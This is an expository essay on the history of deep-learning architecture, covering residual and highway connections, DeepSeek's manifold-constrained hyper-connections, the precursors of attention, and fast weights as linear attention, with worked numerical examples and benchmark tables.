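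In 2016 the same team tested whether the shortcut had to be plain. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* they altered the shortcuts of the 110-layer network, whose average error over several runs was 6.6 per cent. Halving both the shortcut and the correction in every block raised the error to 12.4 per cent, unsurprisingly, since 54 halvings leave less than 10^−16 of the direct signal. A highway-style gate gave 8.7 per cent at best. A gate on the shortcut alone did almost as well as no gate (6.9 per cent), but only if it was nearly fully open when training started. The gated networks could represent everything the plain ones could, so they did worse because they were harder to train. The team also found that the original design slightly obstructed the shortcut path by setting negative values to zero after each addition. Moving that step inside the correction cut the error of a 1,001-layer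 network from 7.6 to 4.9 per cent.

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), by the highway team, proposes that successive layers refine one estimate instead of each building a new representation. Measurements by both the highway and residual teams fit this proposal. In the 50-layer highway networks, most values stayed constant across many layers, and most of the change occurred in roughly the first 10 layers for digits and the first 30 for a harder set of photographs. In the residual networks, the corrections were generally small, and they were smaller in deeper networks.

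Transformers depend on the shortcut more than earlier image networks did. *Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attention part of an image transformer fails to train without one, whereas the other parts lose only some performance and older convolutional networks still do well. But a full-strength shortcut is not always best. *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning* (2026) used a fixed formula to weaken the shortcuts with depth in a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features then got 72.7 per cent of ImageNet images right, up from 67.8 per cent. The proposed explanation is that the shortcut carries features from the early layers into the late ones, where more abstract features should form.

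### Who invented it

Schmidhuber's 2025 timeline leads directly from Hochreiter's thesis to the LSTM, then to Highway Networks and ResNet. The version that akmaier summarises labels the two 2015 papers HW1 and HW2, as though ResNet were the second highway paper. The argument is that a highway network with its gates held open is a residual network.

The ResNet paper describes highway networks as concurrent work and lists three differences. Highway gates have parameters and depend on the data, while ResNet's shortcuts have no parameters. A highway gate can close, and the layer then no longer learns a correction to its input, while ResNet's shortcuts are always open. Highway networks also had not shown accuracy gains at extreme depth, such as more than 100 layers. For the vanishing gradient, the paper cites a 1994 article by Bengio and others rather than Hochreiter's thesis, which was in German.

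ResNet is a special case of the general highway formula, but not of the version used in the highway experiments. The general formula, y = T · H(x) + C · x, has separate gates for transforming and carrying, and setting both to 1 gives a residual layer, H(x) + x. In all their experiments, however, Srivastava and colleagues set C = 1 − T, so opening one gate closes the other and no setting yields a residual layer. The closest is ½H(x) + ½x, which halves the direct signal at every layer. The survey *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision* (2024) accepts that ResNet is a highway network with open gates. It adds that a highway network would hardly reach that state through training, because every gate has its own parameters, and that the two designs had different motives.

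The 2016 experiments partly support both sides. Removing the gates lowered the error from 8.7 to 6.6 per cent. But the gated shortcut that came closest to this result started almost fully open, so the important feature was the undiminished path, which was Hochreiter's principle.

Others trace the idea back further. In 1988 Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a network in which every layer also fed all later layers directly, through "short-cut connections". Schmidhuber replies that a residual connection must have a weight of 1, or close to it, because otherwise the gradient vanishes or explodes. In a Hacker News discussion of his paper, the writer Gwern quoted this reply and, after reading the 1988 paper, was not sure how convincing it was. One reason to doubt the reply is that if every layer connects straight to the output, the error signal can reach any layer through a single connection,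 without being multiplied by a long series of weights. However, this takes a connection for every pair of layers, or 4,950 for 100 layers, and the 1988 network had only three hidden layers, so it was too shallow to need the remedy or to test it.

### Several streams instead of one

For almost a decade, designers changed nearly everything inside the layers and left the formula x + F(x) alone. In a transformer, the running sum that it produces is called the residual stream. All layers communicate through it, and its width is tied to the size of the layers, so widening it normally makes every layer more expensive. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and others proposed in 2024, get around this by keeping n parallel streams, usually four, while the layers stay as they are:

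X_next = M · X + W · F(R · X)

X holds the n streams. The read weights R combine them into one input of ordinary size, the write weights W distribute the layer's output over the streams, and the n × n matrix M mixes the streams. The network learns all three, and their values depend partly on the current input. With a single stream and R = W = M = 1, the formula reduces to the residual layer.

The mixing matrix reintroduces the problem of 1991. A signal that enters at an early layer reaches a late one multiplied by every M in between, and nothing keeps that product near 1. In a model with V4-Pro's 122 steps, an average gain of 7 per cent per step would multiply a signal by about 3,800. In *mHC*, a paper from DeepSeek, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the gain across layers peaked near 3,000 in a model with 27 billion parameters. The model's loss jumped unexpectedly at around training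 step 12,000. Removing the mixing looked unattractive because, in a preliminary test, the mixing accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss.

DeepSeek's answer, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), restricts M to matrices with no negative entries in which every row and every column sums to 1. If two streams hold the values 10 and 2, a matrix with the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) changes them to 8.4 and 3.6, and the total is still 12. Such a matrix moves content between streams but can't amplify the signal as a whole. The product of two such matrices is another one, so this holds at any depth. To obtain one, the model makes all entries positive with the exponential function, then rescales the columns and rows in turn for 20 rounds, using a method that Sinkhorn and Knopp published in 1967. The result is only approximate, and the measured gain reached about 1.6 instead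 of 1, still far below 3,000.

The 27-billion-parameter model with mHC trained smoothly and ended with a loss 0.021 lower than the same model with ordinary residual connections. This advantage shrank only a little between 3 and 27 billion parameters. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 43.8 with ordinary connections, 48.9 with unconstrained hyper-connections and 51.0 with mHC. On competition mathematics, the scores were 22.0, 26.4 and 26.0 respectively. The extra arithmetic is negligible, but the chips have to move four streams in and out of memory at every layer. After Xie and colleagues rewrote the low-level code, mHC lengthened training by 6.7 per cent.

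DeepSeek then built mHC into V4, but Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) later questioned, in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, whether the mixing contributes anything once it is constrained. They trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model that differed only in their connections. In the table, "gates" are the read and write weights, and the score is the average over five benchmarks.

| Connections | Loss | Score |
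|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned gates, constrained mixing (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned gates, no mixing | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned gates, free mixing | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Fixed gates, constrained mixing | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed gates, free mixing | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Free mixing and learned gates both help, but constrained mixing adds nothing when the gates are learned. The constraint makes mixing safe but removes most of its benefit. In the row with fixed gates and constrained mixing, each layer reads the average of the streams and writes the same output to all of them. Constrained mixing leaves that average unchanged, so each layer receives the same input as in an ordinary residual network, and the loss is the same to three decimals.

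At 30 billion parameters, the versions with and without mixing again had identical losses, and their average scores were 62.9 and 62.8, compared with 59.3 for ordinary connections. Zhang and colleagues also trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the normal learning rate to provoke instability. The gradients of mHC spiked to about 1.9 million, while those of the version without mixing stayed bounded. That test was artificial, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, a far larger model, with mHC. Reducing training time is the more practical reason to drop the mixing. Zhang and colleagues found that mHC added 7 to 27 per cent to training time, depending on the width of the model. They cut this to 2.4 per cent at the largest width by dropping the mixing and having groups of four steps share their access to the streams.

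The Chinese company Tencent already uses hyper-connections without mixing in the preview of its Hy4 model. Each stream carries its content forward with a weight of exactly 1, while a write gate controls what a layer adds to the stream and a read gate controls what the layer reads from it. The 1997 LSTM, which did not yet have a forget gate, had the same arrangement around its memory cell.

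## Where did attention come from?

In a transformer, residual connections carry each token's vector from layer to layer, but only attention lets one token affect another. Statisticians were using attention's formula by 1964, and two artificial memories from the 1980s use a very similar one. However, the researchers who introduced attention to translation in 2014 were trying to fix a network that translated long sentences badly.

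### A lookup with three keys

Attention works like a database lookup that accepts near matches. Each stored item has a key, used for matching, and a value, which is its content. Attention scores every key against a query, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and returns the weighted average of the values.

*Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through an example with the query (1, 1) and three stored items. Each item's score is minus the squared distance between the query and the item's key.

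| Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | (1, 3) |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | (4, 1) |

The output is 0.67 × (1, 3) + 0.24 × (0, 0) + 0.09 × (4, 1), or about (1.0, 2.1). The first key matches the query exactly but gets only two-thirds of the weight. If all the scores were ten times as large, it would get 99.995 per cent. The scale of the scores therefore determines whether the output comes almost entirely from one item or blends several.

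An exact lookup would return (1, 3) for this query and nothing for (1.1, 1). Gradient descent can't train through this kind of lookup, because a small change in the query either has no effect or changes the output suddenly. With soft weights, the output changes smoothly, so backpropagation can compute how the query and the keys should change.

Attention also keeps far more of a text than a recurrent state does. After 1,024 tokens, a recurrent layer with a state of 768 numbers still stores only 768 numbers, while one attention layer in the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, stores about 1.6 million.

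### The same average in statistics

In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently published a way to estimate a curve from noisy data. To predict the output at a new point q, their method averages all the observed outputs and gives nearby observations more weight:

f(q) = Σ_i K(q, k_i) · v_i / Σ_j K(q, k_j), for example with K(q, k) = exp(−‖q − k‖² / 2σ²)

Here k_i and v_i are the observed inputs and outputs, and σ is the bandwidth. When σ is very small, the prediction is close to the output of the nearest observation, and when σ is very large, it is close to the mean of all the outputs. With 2σ² = 1, the formula gives exactly the weights in the table above.

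Statisticians know the attention mechanism as kernel regression or kernel smoothing. In *Kernel Smoothing, Cargo Cults, & ChatGPT*, DeLong quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi's reaction to its reappearance: "You Can Do That with Just Kernel Smoothing!?!" In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, Shalizi (2023) also objects to the name "attention" as a "wishful mnemonic", a label that credits software with a human ability.

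Kernel regression uses a fixed rule for similarity. In a sentence, the relevant word may be far from the current one and look nothing like it, as with a verb and its subject. Attention layers therefore learn matrices that turn each word's vector into a query, a key and a value. Weinberger and Tesauro had already fitted a distance for kernel regression in 2007. Such a distance applies the same matrix to query and key, so two points score the same in both directions and no key can score higher than an exact copy of the query. With separate matrices, a verb's query can match its subject's key without the subject's query matching the verb's key.

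### Memories that recall by content

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns of +1s and −1s and restores a damaged one. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the rule in modern notation, which amounts to

q_new = sign( Σ_i (x_i · q) x_i )

The x_i are the stored patterns, and the dot product x_i · q multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose pattern A is eight +1s, pattern B is four +1s followed by four −1s, and the query q is A with its last entry flipped. The dot product with q is 6 for A and 2 for B. The weighted sum of the patterns is 8 in each of the first four places and 4 in each of the last four. All the signs are positive, so the network has recovered A. In general, the network repeats the update until nothing changes, and the updates lower a quantity called the energy.

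Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory of 1988 has many storage locations, each with a fixed random address made of 0s and 1s. As Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) describe it in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, the memory stores an item by adding its content to every location whose address differs from the item's own in at most d places. To read, it averages the contents of all locations within d places of the query and rounds each entry to 0 or 1. Items close to the query share more locations with it, so they count for more in the average.

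In Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, one item can be the address of another, so that looking up the letter a, for example, returns b. The memory could therefore keep addresses separate from contents, as attention does with keys and values. Kanerva also proved that repeated reading can correct even a badly corrupted query. But as *The Kanerva Machine* (2018) points out, the proofs assume random binary data, which limited the memory's use.

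### From handwriting to translation

The word "attention" entered neural network research by other routes. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) notes that Schmidhuber wrote of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, when writing about fast-weight networks whose formula has no softmax. Between 2010 and 2014, several vision networks used attention to choose which part of an image to examine.

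The work that led directly to the transformer began with handwriting. Alex Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) trained LSTM layers to write a given text by predicting pen movements. The pen trace is on average 25 times as long as the text, and nobody knows in advance which movement belongs to which letter. Graves therefore gave the network a soft window, a weighted sum of the characters, with weights from ten bell curves over positions in the text. At each step the network computes how far to slide each curve forward. The squared error was 44 per cent lower than that of the best network without the text, though that network had less information. The weights resemble those of kernel regression, but they depend on a character's position rather than on a comparison with its content.

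In translation, the problem was a bottleneck. The neural systems of 2014 had one recurrent network, the encoder, compress the source sentence into a vector of fixed size, from which a second one, the decoder, wrote the translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector h_j for every source word instead. Before writing word i, their decoder uses its current state s_{i−1} to compute

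e_ij = v · tanh(W s_{i−1} + U h_j)
c_i = Σ_j softmax_j(e_ij) · h_j

A small network scores each source word and is trained with the rest of the model. Its scores set the weights in the mixture c_i, which helps predict the next word. The weights can shift forward or backward through the source sentence, which matters because languages order words differently. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, the model correctly matched "zone" with "Area" first and then worked backwards through the phrase.

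The test used 3,003 news sentences, translated from English into French. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations; higher is better.

| System | Longest training sentence | All sentences | Sentences with only known words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
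| Attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (conventional system) | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention helped most on long sentences, where the bottleneck should do the most harm. Without attention, scores dropped steeply as sentences got longer. The model with attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no drop, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, the older network translated "based on his status as a health care worker" as a phrase meaning "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated it correctly. Moses still scored higher on the full test, where the networks were held back by a vocabulary of only the 30,000 most common words in each language.

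In SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*, Cho recalls that Bahdanau, then an intern, arrived one morning with the idea and explained it step by step on paper. The resulting paper mostly describes the mechanism as a search, and according to Turing Post, Bengio came up with the term "attention". Bahdanau later called the idea nearly obvious and said it became practical only once graphics processors were fast enough.

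### Dropping the recurrent network

In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and others found that simpler ways to score the words, including a plain dot product, also worked well (*A History of Large Language Models*). But attention was still an addition to recurrent networks, which processed text slowly, one word at a time.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrent networks and let the words of a sentence attend to each other. Queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, through three learned matrices, and the formula is

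Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. Dividing the dot products by √d keeps the scores moderate. If a query and a key each have 64 random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product is typically around 8 or −8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where the gradient almost disappears.

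Attention puts any two words one step apart, so the error signal no longer has to survive a long chain of time steps. It also needs less arithmetic for short texts. For n words and vectors of d numbers, the arithmetic grows with n² · d, compared with n · d² for a recurrent layer. With 40 words and 512 numbers, that is about 0.8 million operations against 10.5 million. Beyond 512 words, attention needs more arithmetic than the recurrent layer, which is why V4-Pro compresses its stored text.

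Two further changes address two weaknesses of attention. A single weighted average blurs the words it mixes, so each layer runs eight smaller attention operations, called heads, each with its own matrices. A weighted average also ignores word order, so the model encodes each word's position by adding a pattern of sine waves to the input.

The large transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight graphics processors and scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, compared with 26.4 for the best previous combination of several models. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a sixth of the training computation of Shazeer's mixture of experts from the same year, which scored 26.0.

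### Proofs that arrived afterwards

After transformers succeeded, researchers found their attention formula in work on Hopfield networks, an older model of memory. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, including Hochreiter, 2020) built on earlier attempts to increase the capacity of Hopfield's network. The original network can store only about nine random patterns of 64 entries each, even if small errors are acceptable. In 2016 Krotov and Hopfield found that capacity grows when the network's energy falls more steeply for close matches. A year later Demircigil and others made this drop exponential, which raised the limit for 64-entry patterns to about 4 billion.

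Ramsauer and colleagues extended this version from binary to continuous values, with the energy

E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ_i exp(β x_i · q) + ½ q · q + constant

The slope is zero where q = Σ_i softmax_i(β x_i · q) x_i. The update puts the current q into the right-hand side to get the next one. With β = 1/√d, this is softmax attention with the stored patterns as both keys and values. In the eight-entry example, the softmax turns the dot products of 6 and 2 into weights of 0.80 and 0.20. One update then gives 1 in the first four places and 0.61 in the last four, a blend closer to A. Many attention heads in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, also blend. In the lower layers, it often took more than half of the tokens to account for 90 per cent of a head's weight.

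Kanerva's memory is only approximately equivalent to attention. Bricken and Pehlevan showed that the number of locations two addresses share falls almost exponentially with the distance between them, and softmax weights are also exponential. The match requires all vectors to have length 1 and the softmax's scaling factor, β, to have a suitable value. It fails for distant items, which share no locations, but their softmax weights are tiny anyway. In trained translation transformers with normalised queries and keys, the learned β lay between 10 and 25, within the range that suits Kanerva's memory. This is weak evidence for the link, because the calculation of that range assumes random patterns.

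### What a shared formula proves

The 1982 Hopfield network weights its patterns by plain dot products and keeps only the signs, so the Hopfield result does not show that it computed softmax attention. The version that matches the transformer came three years after the transformer. Kernel regression is a closer precursor, since it used exponential weights in 1964, but it matches the transformer's dot products exactly only if all keys have the same length. For the three keys in the first table, scaled dot products give weights of 0.31, 0.62 and 0.07. The second key gets more weight than the key that exactly matches the query because the second key is longer.

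The proofs also leave out much of what makes a transformer useful. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that the basic match holds for one head whose matrices leave the vectors unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues add learned matrices to get a full attention layer. A Hopfield network repeats its update on the same patterns, while a transformer goes on to another layer with new keys. Bricken and Pehlevan call this difference unreconciled, because Kanerva's memory receives its addresses and contents from outside and cannot learn the ones that higher layers would need.

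Matching formulas are also easy to find. At each training step, gradient descent adds to a layer's weights an error signal e_t multiplied by the input x_t, so after training the layer computes

W x = W₀ x + Σ_t e_t (x_t · x)

The output of a linear layer trained by gradient descent includes a sum that is equivalent to attention without the softmax, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Irie and colleagues trace this result to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early neural network. But if an equivalent formula were enough to count as early attention, every linear layer trained by gradient descent would qualify. The 2014 paper also shows no sign of direct borrowing, as it doesn't cite Hopfield, Kanerva, Nadaraya or Watson.

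A proof found afterwards can still be useful if it leads to better models. Ramsauer and colleagues used Hopfield layers to set records on several specialised tasks, some by small margins. On 75 small datasets the layers ranked first on average, but their lead over the next three methods was not statistically significant. Bricken and Pehlevan's theory implies that queries and keys should have length 1. This seems to help transformers, but others had introduced it a year earlier. Giving the values length 1 as well made no difference to a GPT-2 model.

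The transformer came 53 years after kernel regression, which already used a weighted average. The gap is only three years, starting in 2014, if the idea of attention also includes using a softmax and learning the comparison together with the rest of the network. Schmidhuber's 1991 network falls in between because it learned its keys and values but had no softmax.

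## How did fast weights return as linear attention?

Softmax attention stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Without the softmax, a layer can add all its keys and values into one fixed-size matrix and discard the originals. The matrix's entries are fast weights, which change with every token, unlike the layer's ordinary slow weights. Researchers proposed fast weights in the 1980s for other purposes. By 2025 several developers were using them in large language models, usually alongside some softmax layers.

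### Weights as short-term memory

The idea began in brain theory. Someone who sees a red triangle and a blue square has active cells for red, blue, triangle and square, but the activity alone does not show which colour belongs to which shape. Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, proposed that synapses express such relations by switching rapidly between conducting and not conducting, depending on correlations in the fine timing of the cells' signals. Jerome Feldman published a related scheme of dynamic connections in 1982, which Feldman, Ballard and colleagues (1985), in *Rochester Connectionist Papers*, call the basic reference for changes in short- and long-term memory. Neither scheme had a network that learned by gradient descent what to write into its fast weights.

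Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection a slow weight and a fast weight, which the network adds together. The slow weight holds long-term knowledge, and the fast weight shrinks towards zero by 1 per cent after each update. They trained a network on 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary patterns and then on 5 new pairs, which damaged its recall of the old ones. When they retrained it on only 10 of the 100, its recall of the other 90 at first improved almost as much as its recall of those 10. The network stores each pair across many connections, so correcting a few pairs pushes all the weights back towards their old values. If the fast weights make the correction, it fades as they decay, and the new knowledge returns.

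Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, used a slow network to change the weights of a fast network. Both networks receive the input, and the fast network produces the answer. Gradient descent trains the slow network to make weight changes that reduce later errors.

The slow network can have one output for every fast weight, but it would then need 10,000 outputs for a fast layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. In Schmidhuber's alternative, the slow network has one output for each of the layer's 200 input and output units, and each fast weight changes by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. Linear attention uses this alternative.

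Klaus Bergner, a student, ran two experiments. In the first, the network received a stream of events A, B and C and had to switch its output on at the first B after an A, however long the gap. It learned this within 300 time steps with one output per weight and within 800 with the product rule. In the second, the network had to store which of three slots a driver had parked in while irrelevant inputs flickered. Learning this took up to 6,000 time steps with one output per weight.

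Both fast networks had only three weights, connecting three inputs to a single output. At that size, the product rule needed four outputs from the slow network while the direct scheme needed three, so the experiment could not show the product rule's advantage. The main training method also required a lot of computation, since it tracked a number for every pair of a slow and a fast weight. For the 100-by-100 layer, with a slow network of 20,000 weights, it would have to update 200 million numbers at every step. Schmidhuber notes that Möller and Thrun had published essentially the same general formula for changing the fast weights in 1990. His paper added exact gradient descent for inputs and outputs that vary over time.

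### The same sum in two orders

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, connected the 1991 scheme to the transformer. A linear attention layer starts with a matrix S of zeros and does two things for each token:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ
y_t = S_t q_t

The outer product v kᵀ is a table whose entry in row a and column b is v_a × k_b, which is the product rule of 1991. Substituting the first line into the second gives

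y_t = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_t)

The right-hand side is attention with the raw dot products as weights. The two sides differ only in the order of multiplication. Attention compares the query with every stored key and then adds up the weighted values, while the fast-weight version first adds up the outer products of the values and keys and then multiplies the sum by the query once.

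If two items have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values (5, 0) and (5, 10), their outer products add up to a matrix with the rows (5, 5) and (0, 10). Multiplying this matrix by the query (0.8, 0.6) gives (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6, 10 × 0.6) = (7, 6). Attention without the softmax gives the same result, 0.8 × (5, 0) + 0.6 × (5, 10) = (7, 6). With a thousand items, the matrix would still have four entries, while attention would store a thousand keys and values.

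The weights 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1.4, whereas the softmax would turn them into 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. In 2020, Katharopoulos and others introduced the linear transformer, whose weights also add up to 1. It replaces the softmax's exp(k · q), which can't be computed before the query arrives, with φ(k) · φ(q), where φ is a fixed function applied to keys and queries separately. The layer can then also add up the φ(k) in advance and use that total to normalise the weights.

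Schlag and colleagues describe linear transformers as formally equivalent to the networks of the early 1990s, apart from this normalisation. The equivalence also leaves out a step in the 1991 experiments, which squeezed every fast weight into the range from 0 to 1 after each change. Because of that step, the weights were not a plain sum of outer products, and the derivation does not hold exactly. The fast network also received the input itself instead of a learned query. Even so, the two kinds of network write to memory in recognisably the same way. Other researchers had already linked fast weights to attention in 2016.

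### What happens when keys overlap

In the example, each key retrieves exactly its own value because the two keys are at right angles, which makes their dot product 0. In two dimensions, no third key can be at right angles to both. In general, as Schlag and colleagues point out, a memory with keys of d entries can hold at most d associations without interference. With more than d, a query also retrieves parts of other values.

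Their remedy uses the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960 for training a single layer of weights. Before writing, the layer looks up what the memory currently returns for the new key, and then stores only the difference:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

The slow weights compute β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of each write. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) notes that each update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖S k − v‖². The layer therefore trains a small linear network as it processes the input, with β as the learning rate.

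Suppose a third item has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the value (2, 6). The memory already returns (7, 6) for this key, so with β = 1 the delta rule writes only the difference, (−5, 0). The table compares the result with plain addition.

| Key | Correct value | Recalled after plain addition | Recalled after the delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (6.6, 4.8) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (5, 10) | (6.2, 13.6) | (2, 10) |
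| (0.8, 0.6) | (2, 6) | (9, 12) | (2, 6) |

The newest item is now exact, but both older ones are still wrong. The delta rule can't create room for a third independent key, so it shifts the errors from recent items to older ones. It is more useful when a value changes. If the key (1, 0) comes back with the value (0, 4), plain addition returns the sum of the old and new values, while the delta rule with β = 1 replaces the old value with the new one and leaves the item at (0, 1) unchanged.

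In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), Irie, Schlag and colleagues compared language models with 44 million parameters on Wikipedia text. A transformer reached a perplexity of 34.1 and a linear transformer with plain addition reached 38.3. DeltaNet, the version with the delta rule, reached 35.2, closing about three-quarters of the gap. Replacing the fast layer with an LSTM whose weights were all fast lowered the perplexity to 33.8, slightly better than the transformer's, in a model with 47 million parameters. But like older recurrent networks, this model can't compute a step until it has its output from the previous one.

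### Training the delta rule in parallel

DeltaNet seemed to have the same weakness. To write a token, it needs the error v − S k, and S depends on all the earlier errors. In 2024 Songlin Yang and others found a way to compute the errors for a whole chunk of tokens together. If S₀ is the memory at the start of the chunk, the error for token i is

e_i = v_i − S₀ k_i − Σ_{j<i} β_j (k_j · k_i) e_j

The dot products between keys do not depend on the memory, so a graphics processor can compute all of them in one matrix multiplication. This leaves a small system of linear equations in which each error depends only on earlier ones. The layer solves the system, updates the memory once and goes on to the next chunk. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens then takes 128 sequential steps instead of 8,192.

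This works because the update is linear in S. Hartl and colleagues write it as

S_t = S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The bracket is a generalised Householder matrix, a type for which numerical analysts found compact formulas for long products in the 1980s. A method from another field thus made a rule from 1960 practical for training large networks.

### From control theory to Mamba

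The delta rule changes only what the memory returns for the current key and for keys that overlap with it. When a document ends, a model may need to clear the whole memory, as the forget gate does in an LSTM. Linear attention acquired a similar gate, partly through state-space models.

Engineers use state-space models to describe systems such as aircraft and electrical circuits. The state h changes continuously with an input x:

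h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

The output is a weighted sum of the state's entries. To process tokens, the model treats each input as constant for a short time Δ. If the state is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1, the exact solution is

h_t = e^(−Δ) h_{t−1} + (1 − e^(−Δ)) x_t

*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that this is a recurrent network without the nonlinear function. When Δ is fixed, h_t is a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, which a chip can compute for all positions at once. Albert Gu and others used this for long sequences in their 2021 S4 model. However, a fixed Δ makes the model forget important and unimportant inputs at the same rate.

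Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, computes Δ from the current token as log(1 + e^z), where z is the output of a learned layer. The factor e^(−Δ), which comes from a differential equation, then equals 1/(1 + e^z) and acts as a forget gate. The state keeps 95 per cent of its content when z = −3 and 5 per cent when z = 3.

Irie and Gershman call Mamba a "cell-only LSTM" and point out that earlier networks, such as the Quasi-RNN and the Simple Recurrent Unit, had much the same update. The gates in an LSTM depend on the previous output, so they have to wait for it. Mamba's gates depend only on the input. Every step then has the form h → a h + b with known a and b, and two such steps combine into one of the same form:

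a₂ (a₁ h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂ a₁) h + (a₂ b₁ + b₂)

A chip can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs, combining 1,024 steps in ten rounds. But simple gates of this kind can't perform some computations that a full recurrent network can.

Mamba-2, from 2024, can use a matrix as its state, in which case its update is linear attention with a gate. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that writes several of these designs in one notation, along with plain linear attention and DeltaNet.

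| Design | New memory | What removes old content |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + v kᵀ | nothing |
| Lightning attention | γ S + v kᵀ | decay at a fixed rate |
| Mamba-2 | γ_t S + v kᵀ | decay at a rate chosen for each token |
| DeltaNet | S (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ | correction at the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | α S (I − β k kᵀ) + β v kᵀ | both decay and correction |

Gated DeltaNet has become a common choice. Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's version, gives each entry of the key its own decay rate, so one part of the memory can fade while another persists.

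As in an LSTM, even slow decay eventually erases old content. A gate value of 0.999 leaves 0.03 per cent of it after 8,000 tokens. Hartl and colleagues, who include Sepp Hochreiter, therefore sought a less destructive correction. In their rule, a new item disturbs an old one only if both their keys and their values overlap, whereas in DeltaNet overlapping keys are enough. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, the rule was competitive with Gated DeltaNet and its successors and often did better.

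### Mixing fast weights with softmax attention

Models that use only linear attention are poor at copying text and retrieving exact details, so hybrid models keep some softmax layers. Moonshot released one such hybrid, Kimi Linear, in October 2025. It has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and places three layers of Kimi Delta Attention before each layer of softmax attention. Only a quarter of the layers store keys and values for every token, which cuts the memory needed for them by up to 75 per cent. Moonshot reported that the model generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens in context.

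The most informative comparison is in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, because its baseline was an existing transformer with published training data. That transformer, Olmo 3, has about 7 billion parameters. In three-quarters of its layers, attention covers only the latest 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept the full-attention layers, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens.

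The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, after training on 49 per cent fewer tokens, and matched its loss on web text after 35 per cent fewer. At the end of the main training phase, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions but worse at code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). After a second phase on selected data, it led in all five areas. Merrill and colleagues had doubled the batch size for that phase and used a somewhat different data mixture, so the later lead may not come entirely from the architecture.

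The hybrid's lead on long text also needs qualifying, because part of it came from using a different method to handle longer inputs. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. When the hybrid used Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9, which cut its lead from 14.1 points to 6. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead, 95.8 to 92.8.

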